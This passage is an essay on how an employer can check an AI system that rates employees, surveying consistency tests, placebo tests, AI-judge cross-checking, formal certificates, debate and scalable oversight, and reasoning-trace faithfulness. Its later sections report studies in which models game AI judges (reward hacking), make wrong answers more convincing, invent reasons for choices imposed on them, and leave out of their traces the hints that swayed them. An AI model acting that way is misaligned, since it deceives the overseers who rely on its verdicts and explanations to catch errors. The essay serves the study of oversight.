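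Before blaming the order of the documents, the firm should submit the unchanged file several times, because language models can give different answers to the same input. When Fluri and colleagues reworded forecasting questions, this randomness explained less than 20% of the large contradictions. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), which reports on some 560,000 metamorphic tests of three language models, warns that a change can also alter the meaning by accident. Shuffling could, for example, separate an apology from the message it refers to, so somebody should read each file that produced a contradiction before counting the contradiction as an error.

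The firm can also change the employee's name and check whether the verdict changes, assuming that a name reveals nothing about the quality of her work. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) found that changing demographic details reversed 2.2% of language models' decisions, and that irrelevant cues about authority reversed 5.8%. It also cites a study by Mayilvaghanan and colleagues in which 18 models graded call-centre work, and irrelevant changes reversed between 5.4% and 13% of their decisions. At 5.4%, the firm's system would change its verdict on 540 of 10,000 employees, more than the firm dismisses in a year.

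If the firm compares only group averages, it can miss inconsistent scoring of individuals. In *Bias in the Tails* (2026), AI judges scored the same candidates under eight different names. When the judges saw only the evaluative part of an AI-written summary of each résumé, the gap between a candidate's best and worst scores roughly doubled, but no group of names did consistently better.

Averages can also hide the effects of other irrelevant details. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) added a sentence saying that an applicant had once met a public figure at an airport. This raised GPT-5.6 Luna's rating of the applicant's leadership by 0.19 points when the profile was sparse and lowered it by 0.25 when the profile was detailed. A test that mixed the two kinds of profile might have shown almost no average effect.

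Changing the name on a file will not reveal that a system marks people down for medical leave, because the leave appears in both versions. The firm needs a separate check for each detail it thinks should not count.

Another check is to add a commendation. The system may then raise its opinion of the employee or leave it unchanged, but more evidence of good work should not turn a pass into a fail. Fluri and colleagues ran an equivalent test on bail decisions, using the records of 1,560 real suspects. In 78 cases (5%), GPT-3.5 Turbo refused bail to the suspect but approved it when the researchers made the criminal record worse. That model is long out of date, but *OptimismBench* (2026) found a related weakness in newer ones. In tests where a probability should move steadily in one direction as some quantity increases, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 moved it the wrong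 way in 29% to 33% of cases. However, they never rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone, at least in English.

Praise can also count against an employee, though. A letter thanking her for fixing a botched order shows that somebody botched it, and a careful judge might conclude that she did. The firm should therefore add praise for something unrelated to anything else in the file.

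Finally, the firm can split the year in two and have the system judge each half separately. Someone who meets the standard in both halves must then meet it for the year. Whether this rule holds depends on the standard, but it does hold for the firm's written standard for deadlines and pricing errors. Someone who meets at least 85% of her deadlines in each half meets at least 85% for the year. The limit of three pricing errors a year becomes 1.5 per half-year, so she can make at most one in each half and two in the year.

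The reverse rule, that someone who fails both halves must fail the year, is false, though it sounds just as reasonable. Suppose an employee meets 16 of 20 deadlines from January to June with no pricing errors, then 19 of 20 from July to December with two errors. She fails the first half on deadlines (80%) and the second on errors. For the whole year she has met 35 of 40 deadlines (87.5%) and made two errors, so she passes. A tester who relied on the reverse rule would wrongly accuse the system of a mistake. With a vague standard such as "contributes to the team", it is hard to be sure that even the original rule holds.

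### Consistent and wrong

A system can pass all four checks every time and still judge people badly. Suppose the judge system counts messages. It passes anyone who sent at least 2,000 in the year, or 1,000 in a half-year, and fails everyone else. Shuffling the file, changing the name or adding a customer's letter of praise doesn't affect the count. Anyone who passes both halves has sent at least 2,000 messages, so they also pass the year. Its verdicts are consistent, but it fails everyone who does good work without writing much.

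Chen and Xiao found something similar when they tested two keyword-matching programs alongside the language models. Changes in the résumés' form reversed only 4% and 5% of these programs' comparisons, far fewer than for any language model, but the programs gave the stronger candidate the higher score less than half the time. The programs looked stable partly because the rewritten résumés kept many of the keywords. Chen and Xiao warn that a stable system may just be preserving poor decisions.

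Forecasts can be tested for both consistency and accuracy, since events eventually show who was right. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of repairing a GPT-5.1 system's forecasts of related events, which often contradicted one another. It measures accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). A language model without special training removed every contradiction of the kinds tested, but made the score 4% worse. Moving the forecasts to a nearby consistent set also removed every contradiction, and improved the score by about 3%. The paper's own method, which trained a model to compare the reasoning behind related forecasts, improved the score most, by 9.3%, even though it left 10% to 18% of the inconsistency in place.

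Consistency still provides some evidence of accuracy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka and Sudhir, 2024) found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. Hu and colleagues tested six language models on chess and found that, excluding the rotation test, the models ranked in almost the same order for consistency as for accuracy. This makes sense because a system that understands its subject will avoid many contradictions without trying.

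The correlation may not hold if developers start trying to improve results on the checks. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite, large contradictions between the two fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but large contradictions between reworded versions of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a forecaster trained in a way that improved its results on most consistency checks, but its contradictions between questions and their opposites grew by 37% to 46%. A firm that uses consistency as evidence should keep some of its checks secret from the vendor.

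Testers should also search for contradictions rather than rely on random changes. In another experiment, Fluri and colleagues tested a model that predicts whether a court case involves a violation of human rights. When they reworded a randomly chosen fact, the prediction changed only in cases where it was already close. When they reworded the fact to which the model gave most weight, half of its "no violation" predictions changed. This kind of search requires access to the inside of the model, which the managers in the example have even though they can't follow the reasoning.

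### Effects that cannot be real

A placebo test is a related check for methods that measure a person's effect on an outcome. The tester applies the method to an outcome the person could not have affected. If the results still show an effect, something is wrong with the method or with how people interpret its results.

The best-known examples concern the value-added scores that schools in Washington and elsewhere have used to rate teachers. In *Teacher Quality in Educational Production* (2010), Jesse Rothstein used data from North Carolina to estimate the effect of fifth-grade teachers on what their pupils had learned in fourth grade. A teacher cannot affect what children learned before she met them, so the effects should have been zero apart from chance, but Rothstein found large ones. This is probably because schools don't assign pupils to classes at random. If a principal gives one teacher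 the children who have just had a good year, her class will differ from the others before she starts teaching.

In *Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height*, Bitler, Corcoran and colleagues (2019) applied value-added models to the heights of pupils in New York City. Teachers' apparent effects on height varied almost as much as their apparent effects on mathematics and reading. This variation in height effects came mostly from chance rather than from how schools assigned pupils. For example, one class may contain more children about to have a growth spurt. Chance affects a class's test scores in the same way.

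Neither test measures how wrong the ordinary scores are. Goldhaber and Chaplin showed in 2015 that a value-added model can fail Rothstein's test even if its estimates for current teachers are unbiased. If a principal assigns pupils to teachers by their past results, pupils' progress last year will be correlated with which teacher they have next year, but a model that accounts for past results may still estimate that teacher's effect correctly.

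In *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I* (2014), Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff tested teachers' scores against records for more than a million children, using cases where teachers moved between schools or grades. If the scores are accurate, replacing a low-scoring teacher with a high-scoring one should raise the whole grade's average result by the amount the scores predict. Comparing whole grades avoids bias from how pupils are assigned to classes. On average, results changed by almost exactly the predicted amount, so they concluded that the scores were good forecasts of teachers' effects if the model took account of pupils' earlier results.

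Rothstein reproduced this finding in North Carolina but disputed what it meant. In a comment published in 2017, he applied another placebo test and found that when teachers moved, the new pupils' earlier results tended to change too. The grades were therefore less comparable than the method required, and after adjusting for this he estimated a moderate bias. Chetty and his colleagues replied that the correlation could arise from the calculation reusing the same data, even if the scores were unbiased.

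I would not expect another placebo test to end such a dispute, because each side can explain the result.

Even if Chetty and his colleagues are right, their result is only that scores are unbiased on average across thousands of teachers. A particular teacher's score can still be far off, which matters when an employer uses it to decide whether to dismiss that teacher.

The firm could use both methods if its judge system rates managers partly on their teams' results. For the placebo test, the system would estimate each manager's effect on her team in the year before she took over. If the estimated effects are larger than chance would produce, the firm has probably been giving some managers better teams than others. It could then follow managers who move to see whether their new teams improve by as much as the managers' ratings predict. This takes a year or two but doesn't require a panel to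 decide who is a good manager.

### AI judges that check one another

A vendor might offer a second AI system, or a panel of them, to check the judge system's verdicts. In *The Verification Tax*, Wang proves that no such checker can guarantee a good estimate of the judge's calibration unless somebody supplies correct answers.

Suppose the system gives each of its 10,000 verdicts with 90% confidence, and imagine two worlds in which the files, the verdicts and the stated confidence are all the same. In one world 90% of the verdicts are right, so the calibration error is 0. In the other only 40% are right, so the error is 0.5. A checker that never sees a correct answer has the same information in both worlds and must give the same estimate, v. But

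|v − 0| + |v − 0.5| ≥ 0.5

so the estimate is off by at least 0.25 in one of the two worlds. In the most extreme case, the system is certain of every verdict and is always right in one world and always wrong in the other. The estimate must then be off by at least 0.5 somewhere, which is Wang's general bound. A cleverer checker doesn't help, and neither do more verdicts or access to the system's weights, because all of these are the same in both worlds.

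The proof concerns the worst case, but a checker that knows something about the work can rule out many possibilities about which verdicts are right. Consistency rules help a little. If the system gives opposite verdicts on identical files, at least one must be wrong, but every pair of matching verdicts could still be wrong. A second AI system's usefulness therefore depends on what it knows about good work and whether it makes the same mistakes as the system it is checking.

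Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, assume that a judge without an answer key has to work out its own answer and see whether the other system's answer matches. If there are k possible answers and the judge finds the right one with probability c, the chance that it scores a correct answer above a wrong one (counting ties as half) is

½ + (ck − 1) / (2(k − 1))

When only two verdicts are possible, this is c. A checker that judges employees no better than a coin toss is therefore useless, even if it explains itself fluently. In tests on questions with known answers, AI judges could not tell right answers from wrong ones in research mathematics, but they did well enough to be useful on factual questions and graduate-level science. Chen and colleagues apply the model only to questions with a single correct answer and no written criteria. When there are written criteria,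 checking can be easier than solving, as when the firm's standard only requires counting deadlines.

The formula also assumes that the two systems make their mistakes independently. If they don't, the result becomes ½(1 + c − ρ), where ρ is the chance that the checker accepts a wrong verdict. A checker that accepts 90% of correct verdicts (c = 0.9) and 70% of wrong ones (ρ = 0.7) scores only 0.6, where 0.5 is chance.

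Shared mistakes seem to be common. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that language models' mistakes are becoming more similar as the models become more capable, and that AI judges favour models similar to themselves, even after allowing for differences in accuracy.

This makes agreement between systems hard to interpret. Suppose two systems each judge 90% of employees correctly. If their errors are independent, they agree about 82% of people, and almost 99% of the verdicts they agree on are right. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree about everybody, but only 90% of those verdicts are right. The firm would see more agreement in the second case, even though the second system would no longer help it find the first system's errors.

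Adding judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok scored strategies for defending computer networks. When a weak strategy was labeled "optimal defender", the panel often scored it above the actual optimal strategy.

Training a system to satisfy an AI judge can make its mistakes more convincing. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained small language models this way on school mathematics problems, in a format that suppressed step-by-step reasoning. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The wrong answers also convinced judges that had not been used in training, and a panel of three judges from different developers accepted 55% of them, even though all three had to approve. The problem was much smaller when the model could reason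 step by step and usually got the answer right, because there were fewer wrong answers to accept. A firm should still ask whether the vendor trained its judge system against AI judges like those it now offers as checkers.

Zhou also found that, in mathematics, a judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers instead of 72% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was checking. The firm could likewise have the second system judge every file before it sees the first system's verdict. But Zhou's judge could solve most of the problems by itself, and nobody has shown that an AI system is as good at judging teamwork.

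The firm could also have an AI judge mark every verdict as right or wrong, have people mark a random sample, and use the sample to correct for the AI judge's average mistake. The share of human checks this saves is at most the square of the correlation between the AI judge's marks and the correct ones, so a correlation of 0.7 saves at most about half. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the AI judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, no method of correction can save more than half of the human checks.

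If the firm would otherwise need its panel to check 1,000 verdicts, it would therefore still need the panel to check at least 500, which would take 250 days at half a day each. A more accurate AI judge could reduce that number further, but then the firm would do better to have that system judge its employees, and it would need a way to check it.

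## Checking a verdict one could not have reached

An AI judge has trouble marking answers that it could not work out for itself, but some of these answers are easy to check. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone given 83 and 97 can multiply them to check. There are 600-digit numbers that nobody knows how to factor with today's computers, but a computer given the factors can multiply them in a fraction of a second.

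Multiplying the factors shows whether they are correct, no matter who found them or how. Evidence that makes an answer much easier to check than to find is called a "certificate". If the firm's judge system could attach one to each of its 500 dismissals, the managers could keep the verdicts that passed the check and discard the others. They would not have to follow the system's reasoning, and the system would not have to be infallible, because the check would catch its errors.

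### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematics has the best certificates, because a mathematician can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean and a program can then check that every step follows from the earlier ones. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes Axiom's tool, in which a language model translates a problem into Lean and develops a proof while a separate checker verifies every step. According to Axiom's founding mathematician, the tool has sometimes produced a complete, verified proof for an open research problem in about 24 hours.

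In August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that had been open for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI published a 249-page manuscript and Lean proofs of all ten results. The proofs contained no "sorry", the word that marks a gap in a Lean proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the model generated the arguments and that OpenAI helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs.

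Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each problem, but did not say how many other problems it spent as much on without solving them. This would be a serious omission in a track record, since ten successes mean little without the number of failures. It doesn't weaken the ten proofs, because each one passes or fails the checker regardless of how many others failed.

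Proofs that people must check by reading are less secure. In February 2026 OpenAI published an internal model's attempts at ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after expert feedback, the company thought at least five attempts were probably right but had lost confidence in another it had believed correct. Several more were still under review.

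Even with the August proofs, the checker confirms only that a formal proof establishes a formal statement. A person still has to read the statement and decide whether it expresses the original problem. Lean also has no test for novelty or importance. Scientific American reports that mathematicians found one of Astra's results less novel than it first appeared, because the key step combined ideas from two papers published in 2016 and 2019.

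Certificates like these require an exact specification of what counts as correct and a checker that people have good reason to trust. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe how much AI training depends on these conditions. Training works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can compare an answer with the solution or run the code. Creative writing and open-ended questions can have several good answers, and the scores that models learn from in these areas are only proxies. The criterion "contributes to the team" clearly belongs in this second group.

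An untrustworthy checker can be worse than it looks, because searching for answers that satisfy it also turns up wrong answers that it approves. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) show this on a very small scale. For each of 60 simple arithmetic tasks, they generated up to 2,048 candidate programs and let a checker choose the best. One checker ran the programs, and with 2,048 candidates its choices gave the right output in 83% of tests. The other predicted quality from surface features, such as which operations a program contained. Its choices improved up to about 512 candidates and then got worse, giving the right output in only 10% of tests at 2,048, even though its own scores for them kept rising. A vendor that drafts many justifications for each dismissal and keeps the one an AI judge scores highest would run the same risk.

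### Asking questions instead of reading a proof

Some claims have no certificate short enough to read, but a person can still check them by asking the right questions. Computer scientists call this an interactive proof.

Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. Then he shows her the balls and asks whether he swapped. If the colours differ, she can always tell. If they are the same, she has to guess, and she will guess right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, he has excellent evidence of a difference that he still cannot see. (He should also make sure that neither ball has a scratch.)

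Debate adds a second expert with a reason to expose the first one's false claims. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, human or AI, decides which is right. The hope is that a false claim contains a flaw that the opponent can point out and the judge will recognise.

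Suppose, for example, that a verdict depends on the claim that a salesman's 1,024 orders came to £412,000, and the judge has no time to add up the invoices. The system defending the figure must split the orders into halves and give a subtotal for each. If the subtotals add up to the claimed total and that total is wrong, at least one subtotal is wrong too. The opponent picks a wrong one, and the defender must split that half in the same way. After ten rounds one order is left, and the judge checks its invoice. If the original figure was right, the defender can give correct subtotals throughout, and the invoice will match the defender's last figure whichever halves the opponent picks.

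In the original theory of debate, as *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises it, a judge working in polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. Polynomial time means, roughly, that the judge's work stays manageable as questions get longer. PSPACE covers the questions that a computer could answer with a manageable amount of memory, however long it took. PSPACE is thought to include many questions whose answers have no short certificate.

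Real debaters are imperfect and may be unable to find a flaw in an argument. A dishonest debater might present an argument of several hundred plausible steps, one of them wrong. The opponent may have good reason to think the conclusion is false but be unable to locate the bad step in any reasonable time. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed "prover-estimator debate" to reduce it. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives the probability that each is true, so it doesn't have to identify which one is false. The prover can then dispute one of the probabilities, and the debate moves to that smaller claim.

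The protocol's guarantees hold only if, roughly, the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims. Verdicts on employees close to the cut-off probably fail this condition, since one more missed deadline could reverse them.

### What happened when people judged debates

The experimental results are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier ones. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In 2024, Khan and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judge could not see. These debates did help both human and AI judges, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

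Later in 2024, Kenton and colleagues also tested tasks in which the debaters had no such private information. In these tasks, debate did not consistently do better than asking the judge for an answer, and it could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. The firm's managers have access to every record, as the judges did in these tasks, but a manager who cannot read 20,000 messages is in practice closer to the judges who never saw the text. A debater that quotes the right message gives her information she did not have.

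In the newest experiment, Carro and colleagues tested whether debate could correct mistaken beliefs. They recruited 507 people for five versions of the test. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life, and wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of each pair. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, and each participant judged one debate. About half the participants began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one.

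In the basic version, the share of judges who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a rise unlikely to be due to chance. With a single AI adviser that argued for one assigned answer, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, so having an opponent seems to have helped. Still, more than four judges in ten were wrong after the debate. The percentages suggest that this version had only about 90 judges, so 57.6% is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected from guessing.

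Combining judges worked better. When Carro and colleagues weighted people's votes by their stated confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not raise accuracy further. Individual judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they gave only 28% of the judgments. The judges were laypeople who had read at most 600 words, and managers who could consult the files and take an afternoon might do better. On the other hand, the questions were about facts, and no expert had verified the statements.

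AI judges gained less from the same debates. When nobody had given them a false belief beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but the other two judges got worse. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to under 48%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) similarly found that debate helped on code and logic problems only if the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

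A debater rewarded for winning may also learn during training what sways the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), training with debate led to less of this kind of cheating than ordinary training on an AI judge's feedback. Yet the researchers think that, with current models and protocols, debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. Much of performance appraisal involves value judgements or ambiguous correctness, and the researchers warn that such tasks may behave differently.

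*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the two systems work together, rather than compete, to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can check. The researchers report that this helps most when the judge is much weaker than the systems. This seems sensible for an employer, who has no interest in a contest between them.

The gap in ability between judge and debater matters for any such method. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured it in Elo points, the rating scale used in chess, where a player who is 400 points ahead should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. The paper studied four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one, and estimated how often oversight would succeed if trusted systems supervised stronger ones, which then became the supervisors at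 the next step. At a general gap of 400 points, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a game of hidden roles), 10.0% for spotting a backdoor planted in code, and 9.4% for wargames. All four rates fell as the overseen systems got stronger.

These estimates come from fitted curves and simplified games, so the firm cannot use them to determine its own error rate. They are still evidence against assuming that debate lets a weak judge supervise an arbitrarily strong system.

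### No system can be accurate, trusted and human-level

Debate might improve, and so might its judges. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove a limit that no improvement can remove, using strict definitions of three terms:

- A system is accurate if, in every case, it either gives the correct answer or abstains by answering "don't know".
- A group of people trusts a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate. The assumption may rest on a proof, on tests or on nothing much.
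- A system is human-level if it has some chance of solving every case for which a person has a provably correct solution.

The theorem states that no system can be all three. The proof adapts famous arguments by Gödel and Turing, and the simplest version is short. Let A be a system that examines a computer program and answers "always stops", "does not always stop" or "don't know". Assume that A itself always finishes and gives the same answer each time. Now write a program G that runs A on G's own text:

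```
Program G:
    run A on the text of G
    if the answer is "always stops", loop forever
    otherwise, stop
```

If A outputs "always stops", G loops forever, so A is wrong. If A outputs "does not always stop", G stops, so A is wrong again. An accurate A must therefore output "don't know", and then G stops. Anyone who trusts A to be accurate can use this argument to conclude that G always stops. That person has solved a case that A cannot, so A is not human-level.

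Panigrahy and Sharan extend the argument to systems that make random choices. They also consider training a new version of A that gives the right answer about G, but someone can then write another program that defeats the new version in the same way. Allowing the system to state probabilities doesn't help either, even if these only have to be within 0.25 of the truth. For any such system that always finishes, there is a program that provably stops at least 99% of the time, yet the system always abstains on it.

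The person in the proof gets further than A because she may assume that A is accurate, not because she has any special insight. If that assumption is false, her proof fails. Lucas and Penrose used Gödel's work to argue that machines can never match human minds, and critics replied that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound. Panigrahy and Sharan deliberately claim less. Their theorem concerns only systems that people trust in this sense, and they don't argue that people reason better than AI in general.

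The theorem refutes the combined claim, which a vendor might make, that its system never gives a wrong answer, that customers may take this for granted, and that the system can solve anything a person can. It does not rule out a system that judges employees without error, because it relies on a program that contains the system's own workings and an instruction to do the opposite of what the system predicts, and personnel files contain nothing similar. The closest equivalent in an office might be an employee who reads a forecast of next year's work and tries to do the opposite.

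The theorem also does not limit useful reliability. One mistake in a billion cases would make a system inaccurate under these definitions, and Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that a system subject to their result could still solve a vast number of interesting cases. The theorem is equally compatible with one wrong dismissal in ten and one in ten million. Their definition of accuracy does suggest letting the firm's system answer "don't know". The system now has to pass or fail all 10,000 people, and with this option it could avoid false verdicts when the records contain too little information.

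### Differences the reviewer cannot see

A different limit comes from the reviewer. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, describes an evaluator by the inputs that she can and cannot tell apart. Let P(s) be what a reviewer perceives when she reads file s. Any judgement she reaches from it is some function g of P(s). If two files look the same to her, then

P(s₁) = P(s₂), so g(P(s₁)) = g(P(s₂))

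and she must judge them alike. The proof takes one line and the result is almost obvious, but it has an awkward consequence for anyone who marks a better judge's work. Mahran calls a test "gradable" by an evaluator if any two cases she cannot tell apart have the same acceptable answers. If they have different acceptable answers, she will accept or reject some answer wrongly in at least one of the two cases.

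Suppose the system passes Ruth and fails Daniel, but the reviewer sees no difference in the quality of their work. Unlike the copies used in a consistency check, their files contain different messages about different customers. She will think both deserve the same verdict, so she will conclude that the system made a mistake. But if Daniel's work was worse in a way she missed, the mistake is hers. She cannot tell from her impression of the files whether she or the system is wrong.

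She can use the trick with the coloured balls to learn a little more. She removes the names, shuffles the two files 20 times, and has the system judge them afresh each time. If it fails Daniel's file every time, it is responding to some difference between the files. This doesn't contradict Mahran's lemma, because she tells the files apart by keeping track of them, not by reading them. But the difference could be irrelevant, such as the length of Daniel's email signature. The trick was enough for the colour-blind man, who only wanted to know whether the balls differed, but it doesn't show whether the difference matters, which she needs to know.

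The system would have to show her the difference, perhaps by listing 30 occasions on which Daniel answered a customer only after a second reminder. She had read all those messages but had never compared their dates. Mahran notes that two inputs presented together count as a new input, in which a person may notice what she missed when she saw them separately. If she cannot see the difference however the system presents it, she has to leave the verdict unconfirmed or find a reviewer who can.

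Adding reviewers helps only if one of them can tell apart files that the others cannot. Ten managers with the same training may therefore notice no more differences than one manager would. A reviewer who sees a difference may still misjudge it, as Mahran also stresses. The model is idealised because it leaves out memory and noise. For example, a tired reviewer may well judge the same file differently on two days.

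### Taking a dismissal apart

A dismissal may contain parts that have certificates even if the verdict as a whole has none. Suppose the firm keeps its 85% rule for deadlines, but adds that a sufficiently large contribution to the team can make up for a shortfall. The system fails a woman who missed nine of her 40 deadlines and trained three colleagues. Its verdict depends on at least four claims:

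| Claim | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|
| She missed nine of her 40 deadlines | Nine dated entries in the records |
| No other department caused any of the nine delays | Nothing short, but one email could refute it |
| Meeting 31 of 40 deadlines falls short of 85% | The arithmetic |
| Training three colleagues does not make up for the shortfall | No evidence beyond the facts, only the reviewer's view of the standard |

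The first claim, like a factorisation, is easier to check than to find. Finding the nine missed deadlines may mean searching a year of messages, but checking them takes minutes once the system has listed them. If a reviewer needed an hour to check the cited facts in each file, she could check 500 dismissals in about 500 hours, a quarter of the time the panel would need at half a day each.

The second claim is that something is absent from the records, so nobody can prove it by quoting a message. A debate is a good way to test it, because a second AI system can search the files on the employee's behalf and needs to find only one message in which the warehouse apologises for a late delivery. If it finds nothing, the reviewer learns something, though how much depends on how well it searched and whether the message ever reached the records. Certificates for nine missed deadlines don't show that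 the list is complete, so it also helps that the second system can bring up facts in the employee's favour that the first left out.

A program can check the arithmetic, but only after somebody has made the rule exact. Suppose the opponent shows that other departments caused three of the delays. The written standard has no rule for counting those deadlines. If the firm counts them as met, the woman has met 34 of 40, which is exactly 85%, and she no longer falls short. If it leaves them out, she has met 31 of 37, or just under 84%, and she still falls short.

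Lawyers have the same problem with statutes. In *Closing the Loop*, Heydari and Leowald (2026) propose having a language model translate legal rules into a formal language, so that a small, trusted program can check what follows from them. They build on Catala, a programming language designed for the general rules and exceptions in statutes. If two exceptions give conflicting results, a Catala program returns an error instead of choosing one, and it returns a different error if no rule covers the case. Catala has helped reveal a fault in the software that calculates family benefits in France.

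The guarantee covers only what follows from the translated rules. Heydari and Leowald cite a study in which GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala, and 88.8% of the results were syntactically valid. A valid program can still express the wrong rule, so someone who knows the firm's policy would have to read the translation, but only once for each rule rather than for each employee.

Heydari and Leowald promise less for questions that require judgement, such as whether a penalty is proportionate. Their checker would confirm that an argument addresses every required factor and that its steps connect, and it would identify where the argument relies on judgement. Reasonable people could still reject the premises. In the dismissal case, the checker could establish that the system considered the three trainees, but not that it gave them the right weight.

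If the checkable claims are true and the written rule settles the case, the reviewer doesn't have to know how the system reached its verdict. The dismissal conforms to the standard even if the system reached it for an entirely different reason. When the verdict depends on weighing facts, the reviewer does have to know, because the facts the system lists may not be the ones that determined its verdict. The study of reasoning traces addresses whether they are.

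The firm could refuse to dismiss anyone unless the checkable parts are enough by themselves. This would protect people from weighings that nobody can confirm, but Reddy and Karmakar describe a "legibility tax", in which a format people can check may leave out valid intuitions that are hard to state formally. The system might be right that a man with a spotless record does his team more harm than good but have no fact that would convince a reviewer, and the firm would then keep him.

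## Reading the system's reasoning

When a dismissal depends on how the system weighed the facts, the reviewer needs to know which facts affected the verdict. She can ask the system to explain its verdict afterwards. If the system is a language model that reasons in writing, she can read its reasoning trace, the text it wrote while working towards the verdict. Or she can have a specialist inspect the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes between reading the file and writing the answer.

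Researchers call an explanation "faithful" if it describes what actually produced the output. A faithful explanation can come with a wrong verdict. If the system failed a man because he took medical leave, and its explanation gives that reason, the firm has found a wrongful dismissal. An unfaithful explanation could hide the error by citing missed deadlines instead.

### Explanations written after the verdict

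People can get an explanation afterwards by giving the model the file and the verdict and asking for reasons. The model will produce some, but this procedure doesn't ensure that they are the reasons behind the verdict.

An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, shows that a model can defend a choice with reasons that played no part in making it. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. Where the model had a clear preference, they wrote the opposite choice at the start of its answer and let it continue. In 88% of cases it argued for the imposed choice, although its arguments could not have been the reason for a choice the researchers had made. When the imposed choice was plainly wrong, such as a false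 statement of fact, the model argued for it only 3% of the time. Made-up reasons may therefore be a bigger problem when a system judges whether someone "contributes to the team" than when it counts deadlines.

The firm could run a similar test by telling the system that it had reached the opposite verdict on 100 files and asking it to explain. If reviewers find these explanations as convincing as the real ones, the real ones are weak evidence.

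A reviewer can also test a single explanation by changing the facts it cites and running the system again. If it cites nine missed deadlines, she can edit a copy of the file so that the employee met all nine. If the verdict changes, the deadlines mattered. If it stays the same, the deadlines may have been irrelevant, or another failing may have been enough to produce the same verdict.

Managers' explanations have the same weakness. Yampolskiy mentions experiments in which patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated made up reasons for what they had already done.

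### What traces leave out

A trace is more likely to be faithful because the model writes it before the answer and can use it to reach that answer. But the answer may not depend on the trace. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes a 2023 study in which Lanham and colleagues cut traces short or inserted errors, and found that models could still reach the correct answer. It also cites Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how it works inside.

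The usual test now is to plant a hint. The tester asks the model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably influenced it, and a faithful trace should mention that influence. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%, as reported in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

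Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions. In 10,276 runs the model switched to the hinted answer, and 69.7% of the traces acknowledged the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no strong relationship to the size of the model. It also depended on the hint:

| Planted hint | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
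| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
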